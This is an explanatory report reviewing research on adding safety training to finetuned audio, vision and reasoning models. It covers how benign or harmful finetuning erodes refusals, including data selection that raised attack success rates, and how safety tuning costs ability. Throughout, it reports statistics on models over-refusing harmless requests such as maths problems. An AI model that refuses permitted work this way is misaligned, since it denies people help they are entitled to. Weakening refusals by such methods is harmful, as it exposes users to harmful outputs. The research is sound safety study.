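# Adding safety training to a narrowly finetuned model, and what it costs in other abilities

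## What does it mean to add safety to a model that is already finetuned?

Safety tuning is further training of a language model on examples of safe behaviour, mostly refusals of harmful requests. Developers usually do it before they release a general-purpose model. Other people then finetune the released model by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for their own purpose. Some of them then find that the finetuned model answers requests it should refuse, so they do another round of safety tuning. This can restore the refusals, but it can also make the model worse at the work they finetuned it for or make it refuse harmless requests.

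*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model language and general knowledge but no guardrails. Finetuning on curated data then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Finetuning for a specific task comes last and may weaken those refusals.

### A voice assistant in four stages

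Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers factual questions over the phone.

1. It picks a text model that already refuses harmful requests in writing.
2. It attaches a speech encoder, a network that turns a recording into a series of vectors, and an adapter that converts those vectors into the form in which the text model receives words. It trains the combination on a few thousand recorded questions with their answers. None of the recordings contains a harmful request.
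3. A tester reads harmful requests aloud, and the assistant answers many of them.
4. The company collects examples of spoken harmful requests with refusals, and trains the assistant again.

The trouble this report is about begins in the fourth stage.

Real systems follow a similar plan. In the speech experiments of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained the encoder and adapter together and left the language model unchanged. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) describes this "frozen backbone" approach as a common way to protect the text model's abilities. Other teams also update the language model, which can make it forget some of its text behaviour if the dataset is narrow. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), ordinary next-word training on narrow speech data caused more of this forgetting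 than training that included distillation from the text model.

Refusals survive the move to speech much better in some models than in others. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) played harmful prompts in a synthetic voice to models of this kind. Five refused between 60% and 100% of the prompts, while a sixth, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost none. To find where refusal depends on the internals of Qwen2.5-Omni, they erased from its activations a single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. At layer 16 of the language model, this lowered their measure of the lean toward refusal by 7.10, from an average of 6.85 to just below zero. At the interface between speech and text, it changed the measure by only 0.013. The size of the layer 16 effect is uncertain because the harmless prompts came from templates and differed in form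 from the harmful ones. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the drop was 1.79. Still, the assistant's refusals seem to depend largely on the text model it was built on, so changing that model's weights can change them.

### What the training changes

A language model computes with large matrices of numbers, its weights. Full finetuning adjusts all of them. An adapter is a small set of added trainable weights that changes a larger, mostly frozen model, and the speech adapter above is one example. The most common kind for text models is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. They keep the original matrix W₀ fixed and learn a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

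h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 as example sizes. With these sizes, W₀ holds 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. In practice a constant, α/r, scales the product BA. After training, a developer can add the scaled product to W₀ to get a single matrix, so the model runs no slower.

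A LoRA change can alter a model's original behaviour even though the original weights are frozen. Every input passes through the sum W₀ + BA, so while the change is active, it can affect refusals, reasoning or anything else that depends on that matrix. Freezing W₀ does make the change reversible, since subtracting BA restores the earlier model.

Safety tuning can use full finetuning or LoRA, and it comes in two main forms. In supervised safety tuning, each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants, usually a refusal, and training raises the probability of that response word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses two responses to each request, a preferred one and a rejected one. Write π for the probability the model now gives a response, and π₀ for the probability a fixed reference copy gives it, usually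 the model as it was before this round. DPO computes a margin

m = log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

and minimizes −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains counted from the reference. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference copy acts as an implicit constraint that keeps the new model near the old one. For the phone assistant that is only partial comfort. The preference data contain harmful requests and perhaps some borderline ones, and nothing in the formula compares the two models on a question about the polio vaccine.

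### Forgetting, and the three numbers that reveal it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on something new. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures it as accuracy on task A after training on A, minus accuracy on A after further training on B. The alignment tax, called the safety tax in work on reasoning models, is the drop in other abilities that safety or preference training causes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the pretrained model's general evaluation score minus its score after safety training. This is the same subtraction, with general abilities as A and safety as B. For a model that is already finetuned, the first score needs to come from the finetuned model. The phone company therefore needs to compare against its assistant as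 it stood just before stage four, because a comparison with the original text model would also include the effects of the speech training.

Three measurements belong together here. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, report all of them:

- The attack success rate is the number of harmful requests the model complies with, divided by the number of harmful requests tested. They used 240 requests, with a second model as judge.
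- The over-refusal rate is the number of harmless requests the model refuses, divided by the number of harmless requests tested. The useful test items are ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).
- Task ability is the score on whatever the model is for, such as answer accuracy or the similarity of generated code to a correct version.

Any one of these measures can look good when the model is bad. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and so might a model that can no longer produce a coherent answer, because incoherent output is harmless. Task scores can miss over-refusal because ordinary test questions rarely resemble anything a model would refuse. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed safety examples into task training, task scores stayed similar while over-refusal rose.

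Over-refusal tests are harder to build for speech. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) pairs speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sound that makes it innocent, such as the noise of a game or an emergency response. Twelve audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these clips. Human raters judged 95.3% of a sample harmless in context, so a few of the refusals may be defensible. Still, the range shows how many harmless requests a voice assistant can refuse without any change in its attack success rate. The paper also combines correct refusals and over-refusals into a single score, which falls to zero for a model that refuses everything. This score doesn't include task ability, the third number, which still has to be measured separately.

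### Why safety comes late

The company started with a safe model. The model's developer had done the safety training, using data that developers often don't publish, and the company later finetuned the model on its own data. Hsiung and colleagues reproduced this sequence with Llama-2-7B, an older model. After they trained it on about 7,700 safety examples, its harmfulness score was 3.33%. Further finetuning on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, raised the score to 32.33%, while finetuning on a set of chat summaries instead raised it to 29.67%. Adding a new input type can also weaken safety. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that models became less safe after image training, even on safe data, and over-refused after subsequent safety tuning.

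In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied the case closest to the phone assistant. They finetuned three audio models on harmless recordings, mainly a set of 6,083 spoken factual questions. They froze the speech encoders and used LoRA to train the language model behind them. Then they played each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, spoken in a synthetic voice.

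They also varied which recordings went into training. They computed how close each harmless clip's encoding was to that of any harmful request, and in some runs they kept only the closest clips. This closeness had little to do with what the clips were about. In one encoder's space, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was next to a request for hacking instructions.

| Attack success rate on AdvBench (%) | Before finetuning | Random 25% of clips | Closest 25%, by the model's own encoder | Highest in any run on these questions |
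|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 58.08 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | 37.69 |

The 87.12% came from the quarter of clips whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. A company that finetunes on whatever recordings it has is closer to the random column, where the results are milder but not reassuring. With a random 75% of the clips, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 32.69%; with a random 50%, it fell to 2.88%, which is lower than before finetuning. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the recordings behind the 87.12% result, the rate after training was 0.96%. It would be hard to guess in advance whether a given dataset will make a model more or less safe.

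The models refused less after finetuning but kept most of their reasoning ability. On a set of spoken reasoning problems, a Kimi-Audio version with an attack success rate of 65.58% scored 58.4%, against 63.7% before finetuning. Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4 points and Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7. Kimi-Audio's loss was larger on one kind of logic puzzle, where its score fell from 68.0% to 51.6%. Placing an instruction to refuse harmful requests before the conversation lowered the same Kimi-Audio version's attack success rate to 0%. This is an easy fix, and it suggests that the model still had much of its ability to refuse. But Roh and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so we don't know how many harmless requests the model would also refuse with this instruction.

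Harmful training data do more damage, even when the subject is narrow. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on about 1,800 examples of racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. They tested the model on 250 ordinary questions about unrelated images and 150 text prompts. Another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers counted. These scores are not attack success rates, and counting only the worst answer raises them.

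At rank 128, the average score was 70.71 on the image questions and 41.19 on text alone. The original model averaged 1.37 on images. At rank 8, the image score was already 39.12 but the text score was only 1.19, so a text-only check would have found nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval also report a large effect when just 10% of the training data was harmful. They give 39.12 for that run too, with the same margin of error as the rank-8 run. Two different experiments rarely match that closely, so one of the numbers may be a mistake.

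They also tried to repair the model by training it again on about 2,000 safe examples from a different subject. This small-scale version of late safety tuning cut the misalignment score by about 42%, from 70.71 to 40.79. Their results don't include an over-refusal rate or task score, which would help show whether the repair harmed the model in other ways.

### Two directions of forgetting

Safety training can erode a model's other abilities, just as training on a task can erode its safety. The audio and image experiments above mostly measure the loss of safety. Researchers in continual learning study how to train a model on new tasks without losing what it learned earlier. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that the field's classical methods have been studied more for how well they preserve earlier tasks than for how well they preserve safety. Some researchers have recently looked for ways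 to stop later training from eroding safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for instance, assumes that a provider makes a model safe and a user then finetunes it. The phone company in stage four has the reverse problem, because its assistant already has the abilities and the new training is for safety.

Ung and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on every pairing of three question-answering tasks with three safety tasks, in both orders. When safety tuning came second, the change in question-answering accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 16.9, and was about a point or less in six of the nine pairs. When the question-answering task came second, safety fell by 0.8 to 46.9 points. In each of the nine pairs, safety fell more in this order than question-answering accuracy did in the other.

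This is somewhat reassuring for the company, but less than it seems. In two of the three safety tasks, the model had to label statements as toxic or answer questions without social bias, in much the same question-and-answer format as the ability tasks. A model can learn to do that without learning to refuse anything, so over-refusal, probably the most likely side effect of training on refusals, had little chance to show up.

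A remedy shown to work in one direction may not work in the other. Roh and colleagues could often protect safety by choosing harmless recordings far from harmful requests, but safety tuning has to use examples about harmful requests. Another remedy is to train a model to match its own earlier outputs. If the earlier model was safe, matching it on harmful requests preserves the refusals. But the phone assistant's earlier version answered harmful requests, so the company would have to match it on ordinary questions only, and choose questions that represent everything the assistant should still be able to do.

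## How much ability does added safety training cost?

Estimates of how added safety training changes accuracy range from a slight gain to a loss of 31 points. Most come from models that had learned to take images as input or to reason at length before answering. These models had also become less safe, so researchers trained them again on safety data. The results differ largely because training on some safety data makes a model refuse far too often, and some tests don't detect this.

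### Safety tuning after vision training

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues followed LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a 2023 text model with safety training, through each stage of further training. They first gave it image input using the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, after filtering unsafe text and images out of the training data. They then finetuned the result on VLGuard, a safety dataset of about 3,000 image questions with answers. About two thirds of the answers are refusals. In a separate run, they mixed VLGuard into the vision training data instead.

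All figures below are percentages. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, and the last four rows give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images.

| | Text model | After vision training | Safety tuning afterwards | Safety data mixed into vision training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, text | 10.4 | 54.4 | 0.7 | 44.8 |
| Attack success rate, images | – | 96.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
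| Over-refusal rate, XSTest | 68.0 | 19.6 | 73.2 | 21.2 |
| MMBench | – | 65.3 | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| MME | – | 61.2 | 2.0 | 61.2 |
| SEED-Bench | – | 67.1 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Average accuracy | – | 64.3 | 42.3 | 64.1 |

Safety tuning afterwards removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it raised over-refusal from 19.6% to 73.2%, close to the original text model's 68.0% on the same questions. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, over-refusal rose far above the original text model's rate. The Vicuna text model refused 27.3% and its vision version refused 25.3%, but safety tuning raised the vision version's rate to 92.8%.

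Average accuracy fell by 22 points, and MME accounts for 88% of the lost points. Each MME question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost all ability to interpret images could still score about 50% by guessing. To score 2%, a model must either identify the right answers and give the wrong ones, or write something that the scoring program can't match to either option. The second is far more likely, and refusals would have this effect. Lee and colleagues suggest the model lost what it learned in vision training. The other two benchmarks are probably a better measure of that loss, and their average fell from 66.2 to 62.2. Anyone trying to repair the model needs to know whether it is refusing or has lost ability, though a refusal is no more useful to a user than a wrong answer.

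Mixing the safety data into the vision training caused almost no loss of accuracy or increase in over-refusal, but the attack success rate on text was still 44.8%. A company whose model is already finished would have to repeat the earlier training to use this option.

Lee and colleagues also tried preference training with DPO. For this they used a vision version of Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but no earlier preference training. With text-only preference data, the attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text and barely moved on images, from 95.4% to 90.8%. The cost was small: over-refusal rose from 14.4% to 18.8%, and no benchmark changed by as much as a point. (The reported average drops from 65.3 to 63.4, but the three scores behind it average 64.9.)

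Preference data with images improved safety much more. The attack success rate fell to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images, while over-refusal rose to 42.0%. MME again accounted for nearly all the loss in other abilities, falling from 63.2 to 50.2, while the other two benchmarks changed by a point or less. Preference training therefore reduced other abilities less than supervised tuning did, but it also improved safety less. Its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was one fortieth of the rate used in vision training, and this may account for some of the difference.

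### The same data at almost no cost

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) had reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They took models that had already finished vision training and finetuned them on their safety dataset, VLGuard, together with 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data. On FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as pictures of text, the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 90.4% to zero. With LoRA, the same model's average on two sets of image questions rose from 61.4 to 62.8. With full finetuning, the 13-billion-parameter version's average fell from 64.6 to 64.2. Scores on a test of general knowledge changed by less than a tenth of a point for both models.

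Over-refusal did rise. With full finetuning, the 7B model went from refusing 8.8% of harmless XSTest questions to refusing 19.2%, and the 13B model went from 14.8% to 22.8%. "Almost no cost" is a fair description of the ability scores, but it understates the rise in over-refusal.

Zong and colleagues also trained without the 5,000 ordinary examples. The average on image questions held at 61.6, but over-refusal rose by about 50 points to 58.4%. Lee and colleagues found a similar rise, 54 points, when they tuned on VLGuard alone. The two papers differ on image accuracy, but Zong and colleagues didn't use MME, which accounted for most of the accuracy loss in Lee and colleagues' results.

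In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) tested VLGuard on newer models, also without the 5,000 ordinary examples. Each cell gives accuracy before and after safety tuning.

| | MMStar (single images) | MMMU (one or more images) | MMT-Bench (several images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.1 → 31.1 | 36.4 → 33.0 | 50.5 → 45.0 |
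| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.5 → 51.5 | 51.0 → 41.6 | 62.9 → 45.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.9 → 61.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 60.7 → 58.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 69.8 → 49.1 | 61.3 → 43.6 | 61.3 → 40.8 |

Ding and colleagues examined the failures and found that most of the responses began with "I'm sorry". The worst losses were in MiMo-VL, a reasoning model, and they had added generated chains of thought to its training examples. Qwen2-VL also did badly, but they used a version that other researchers had tuned, so its training settings may have contributed.

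InternVL lost only one to two points on the ability tests, but those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image requests that look risky, its refusals rose from 5.7% to 87.3%.

### Teaching the model to look before it refuses

Ding and colleagues then built their own dataset, MIS, for Multi-Image Safety. Each example pairs a request with two images, and the danger can come from the combination. The training responses describe the images and reason about the possible harm before declining. Ding and colleagues used about 4,000 of these examples with 500 ordinary questions.

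After this training, InternVL's attack success rate on the hard part of the test fell from 84.5% to 0.2%, while its average over five general benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 61.3. Most of that gain came from a benchmark with several images per question, where practice on pairs of images plausibly helped. Three other models' averages rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Even when the training left out the 500 ordinary questions, InternVL's average stayed at 60.5.

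The abstract of the 2026 conference version, by Ding and colleagues, describes this as preserving general capabilities "without any trade-offs". That holds for the benchmark averages, but refusals on MOSSBench rose from 5.7% to 20.3%. On the harmless half of MSSBench, a test in which the image determines whether a request is safe, the share of acceptable responses fell from 99.7% to 87.7%. Some of these failures are debatable. In one, the model gave advice on a tennis grip but was marked wrong for also noting that the player in the picture was a young child and suggesting protective gear.

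In the most informative experiment here, Ding and colleagues kept the MIS requests but had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to begin with "I'm sorry". InternVL's average ability was modestly lower than with the original answers, at 59.9 instead of 61.3. Its share of acceptable responses on the harmless half of MSSBench was 43.7% instead of 87.7%. The wording of the safe answers therefore had a large effect on over-refusal.

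They saw another collapse on a single benchmark when they tuned MiniCPM-V 2.6 on text-only safety data. Its MMMU score fell from 46.0 to 4.3, while the other four scores fell by 1.3 to 4.4 points. As with MME, an average would hide this drop. The cause could be a problem with the answer format or an error in the recorded score, and the drop is hard to interpret as a loss of knowledge.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

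*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added safety training to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Other researchers had made s1.1-32B by finetuning a Qwen text model on worked solutions. The safety training was full finetuning for five passes through 1,000 safety examples, with no ordinary questions mixed in.

The comparison is between two datasets, DirectRefusal and a sample from SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the SafeChain sample, the model reasons at length about the particular request before declining. The harmfulness score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that drew an answer an automatic classifier labeled harmful.

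| | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe but removed more ability than reasoning training had added, leaving it worse on all three tests than the Qwen model it came from. This mistake is easy to make because the whole run took only ten minutes on eight processors.

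Training on refusals with reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests. Both the loss in accuracy and the gain in safety were smaller than with refusals without reasoning. The ten-point drop on AIME24 amounts to only three problems, because the test has 30, but scores on the other two tests also fell. SafeChain had reported gains on some reasoning tests, which Huang and colleagues note they did not reproduce.

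They tested two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to measure ability. With direct refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score fell from 55.6 to 40.4, and its harmfulness score fell from 50.7 to 6.3. With reasoned refusals, it lost only one point on GPQA, but its harmfulness fell only to 42.1. LIMO-32B fell from 49.5 to 34.9 on GPQA with direct refusals, and its harmfulness fell from 29.5 to 1.2. With reasoned refusals, it lost 8 points on GPQA and got no safer, with a harmfulness score of 30.5.

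The harmfulness scores count some mild answers as harmful, including one that named a Spanish swear word. More importantly, Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. A model trained only on refusals might also refuse maths problems, and these results don't distinguish such refusals from failed attempts.

### Newer measurements on reasoning models

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety methods on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, smaller models trained on the full model's outputs. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model's better answers. The model earns separate rewards for recognizing harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping its reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful alternatives. The training also includes maths, coding and general questions, and uses gradient projection to remove the part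 of each safety update that would worsen performance on those questions.

The scores below are averages over two maths tests, two coding tests and one knowledge test. STAR-1 is supervised tuning on safety examples that include reasoning. Alpha-Align and GRPO use reinforcement learning, and in the GRPO runs the only reward was for a safe response.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
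| STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| Alpha-Align | 43.98 | 59.95 | 64.36 |
| GRPO | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

Most of the losses are between one and six points, far below the 31 points lost with direct refusals. Alpha-Align lost 9 points at 14B, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a small loss. Larger models didn't consistently lose less, since STAR-1's loss grew from 2.5 points at 1.5B to 4.7 at 14B.

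Sun and colleagues count the safety tax as zero when performance rises, so SAVeR² had an average tax of zero for the 1.5B and 14B models and 0.68 points for the 7B model. Their claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax slightly overstates the result, because the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The score was even lower when they left out the reasoning questions (30.13) or gradient projection (32.53).

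The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 86.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the safety training and 85.29 after it. This is encouraging for very large models, but a knowledge test can't show whether maths or coding got worse.

Over-refusal was again a larger problem than lost ability. Across three test sets of harmless prompts, the 7B model refused 4.67% before safety training and 47.67% after SAVeR². Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data lowered the rate to 22.33%, still almost five times the starting rate. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without these added prompts. So the 7B model that lost less than a point of ability seems to be the one that refused nearly half of the harmless test prompts.

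### Why the estimates differ

Each experiment used its own ability tests, so the changes in this table are only roughly comparable. The ordinary examples are those added to the safety dataset, and don't include the roughly 1,000 harmless examples already in VLGuard.

| Model and safety data | Ordinary examples added | Change in average ability (points) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat with vision, VLGuard | none | −22.0 | 19.6 → 73.2 |
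| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLGuard | 5,000 | −0.4 | 14.8 → 22.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard | none | −1.6 | 5.7 → 87.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MIS | 500 | +0.8 | 5.7 → 20.3 |
| s1.1-32B, direct refusals | none | −30.9 | not measured |
| s1.1-32B, reasoned refusals | none | −7.1 | not measured |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, SAVeR² | maths, coding and general questions | −0.7 | 4.7 → 47.7 |

The evidence is strongest for the form of the safe responses. Ding and colleagues varied it while holding the requests fixed, and Huang and colleagues found a large difference between short and long refusals on the same model. VLGuard's refusals aren't especially short, since many include an explanation, but they tend to begin with the refusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting safety data to resemble the target model's own outputs improved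 average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% on R1-ACT, compared with ordinary supervised tuning. The next section discusses why this helps.

Ordinary examples also matter, at least for over-refusal, as Zong and colleagues showed by removing them. They can't be the only factor, because MIS kept InternVL's ability intact without them.

The amount of training probably contributes as well. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for five epochs, while Ding and colleagues trained InternVL on MIS at a tenth of that rate for two epochs. None of these papers varied the rate with the same data and model, so it's unknown how much of the 31-point loss lighter training would have avoided.

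Training order alone doesn't reliably predict how much ability a model loses. Lee and colleagues found a large loss when safety training came last and almost none when they mixed all the training data together, but Zong and colleagues also put safety training last and found little loss. The choice of model seems to matter more. After training on VLGuard, InternVL lost about 2 points on MMT-Bench and MiMo-VL lost 20, though the two runs also differed in the format of the training data.

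The measured loss of ability also depends on the test. On two-option questions with strict scoring, a change in how a model answers can produce a near-zero score, while scores on other multiple-choice tests may barely change. Long maths problems depend on the chain of thought, which training on short refusals may disrupt. Neither kind of test is a good measure of over-refusal. Among the experiments here that tuned a finished model for safety and substantially lowered its attack success rate, over-refusal rose in every one that measured it. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, SafeChain had the lowest over-refusal, at 2%, but it raised the average safety score only from the untreated model's 51.7 to 59.3.

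### Which models the evidence covers

The image experiments cover models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA-2 generation of 2023 to MiMo-VL in 2025. The reasoning experiments cover models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus the single model with 671 billion, and all of those models descend from Qwen or DeepSeek releases of 2024 and early 2025. None of the retrained models came out in 2026.

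LLaVA-style models and reasoning models are also broader than the narrowly finetuned models this report is mainly about. LLaVA-style training covers many kinds of image question, and a reasoning model can still hold a conversation. The phone assistant learned its job from a few thousand recordings of one kind, so it may be less able to keep working well when new training disturbs it. The few results for audio models, discussed later with the effects of scarce data, are closer to its case.

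## Why does safety training change abilities it never mentions?

In stage four, the phone company trains its assistant to refuse spoken harmful requests. None of the new examples is about vaccines or geography, yet the assistant may answer fewer questions about them afterwards. One possible reason is interference, where the weight changes that produce refusals also damage the computation behind other answers. Another is that the assistant now refuses these questions too, although it could still answer them. A third is that the form of its answers has changed, so that a scoring program can't read them or the assistant stops reasoning too early.

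All three lower a benchmark score, but the failed answers look different.

| Cause | What the failed answers look like | What should bring the score back |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Real attempts in the right format, with wrong content | Practice on the ability itself |
| Spreading refusal | Apologies, often with no attempt | Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Changed form | Right content the scorer can't match, or reasoning that stops early | More flexible scoring, or practice with the expected format |

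### Two losses, one set of weights

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired responses a low probability. Write L_ref for the loss on an ability the company wants to keep, and w for the model's weights. The gradient g_ref lists how fast L_ref rises as each weight increases. For a small change d in the weights,

L_ref(w + d) ≈ L_ref(w) + g_ref · d

The dot product g_ref · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, the ability gets worse.

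Safety tuning changes the weights by d = −η g_safe, where η is the step size and g_safe is the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. This step does not depend on g_ref, but it changes the ability's loss by about −η (g_ref · g_safe). That loss rises when the dot product is negative, which means that the two gradients point in opposing directions overall across the shared weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_safe = (3, 4), g_ref = (−2, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The resulting step, (−0.3, −0.4), changes the safety loss by 3 × (−0.3) + 4 × (−0.4) = −2.5, a large improvement. It changes the ability's loss by (−2) × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.2, so the ability gets slightly worse. Gradient projection, which a later section covers, removes the harmful part of such a step.

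The approximation holds for one small step. Both gradients change as training goes on, so the total damage isn't simply 0.2 times the number of steps.

A rising loss also doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. L_ref rises whenever the correct answer becomes less probable, whether the probability moves to a wrong answer, an apology or the correct answer in different words. In this sense all three causes involve conflicting gradients. To show that the ability itself is damaged, researchers need to look at the model's answers or its internal states.

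In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee and colleagues compared their vision version of LLaMA-2-Chat with two further-trained copies, one tuned on the safety dataset VLGuard and one trained on more conversations about images. They gave all three models harmful text requests and measured the cosine similarity between the starting model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, and those of each copy. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The hidden states of the copy with more image training stayed close to the starting model's throughout, while those of the safety-tuned copy moved away, especially in the higher layers, where similarity fell to nearly 0.7.

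Lee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training change the model in fundamentally different ways. This fits interference but is weak evidence for it, because they measured the difference on harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse such requests should process them differently, even if its other abilities are unharmed. The same comparison on ordinary image questions would be more informative.

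### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of spreading refusal. They took a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused anything and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The share of GSM8K school maths problems that the model refused rose from 0% to 95.75%. An accuracy test would have made this refusal look like an almost total loss of maths ability.

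Xue and colleagues attribute this to "refusal triggers", the parts of a harmful request that training links to refusal, including harmless ones. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, the harmless parts include "can you help me" and "create a video". To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A model trained only on refusals refused 100% of these cleaned-up requests. A model trained with harmless examples making up 80% of the loss still refused 71.37% of them, and 45.38% of loose paraphrases that left out several details.

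Xue and colleagues then replaced the Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless examples made from the cleaned-up requests, and the model refused only 0.99% of the maths problems. In a Qwen2.5 model, maths refusals were 30.4% with Alpaca and zero with the matched examples. The problem was probably refusal rather than lost ability, because so few examples, none chosen to teach maths, could hardly have rebuilt a lost ability. However, they counted refusals by keyword and didn't report how many problems the models solved, which would have shown whether the models could still do the maths.

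The matched examples left the Llama model more vulnerable to one set of harmful requests, with an attack success rate of 7.95%, compared with 1.36% with Alpaca. The model also still refused 59.21% of a difficult set of harmless requests, up from 16.83% before training. Refusal triggers explain the filing cabinet example better than the maths result, since school maths problems share little wording with harmful requests.

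Safety tuning can make a model more likely to refuse normal prompts before any refusals appear in its answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks the probability of refusal during safety tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B and finds that it reached about 10% for a normal prompt in the early and middle parts of training. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the responses to similar prompts. This is much like the dot-product condition above, except that here refusal carries over.

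A model that takes images can refuse a harmless question because it starts with a word found in harmful training questions. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the opening words of the questions in VLGuard. "What" begins more than 80% of the harmless questions, while "share" appears only in harmful ones. After tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 2.69% of harmless test questions. When the researchers reworded the same questions to begin with "Share", it refused 90.83%.

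Its accuracy on four sets of ordinary image questions barely changed. Three scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points and one rose by 1.8. The model could clearly still interpret images, and the refusals were almost undetectable from these scores.

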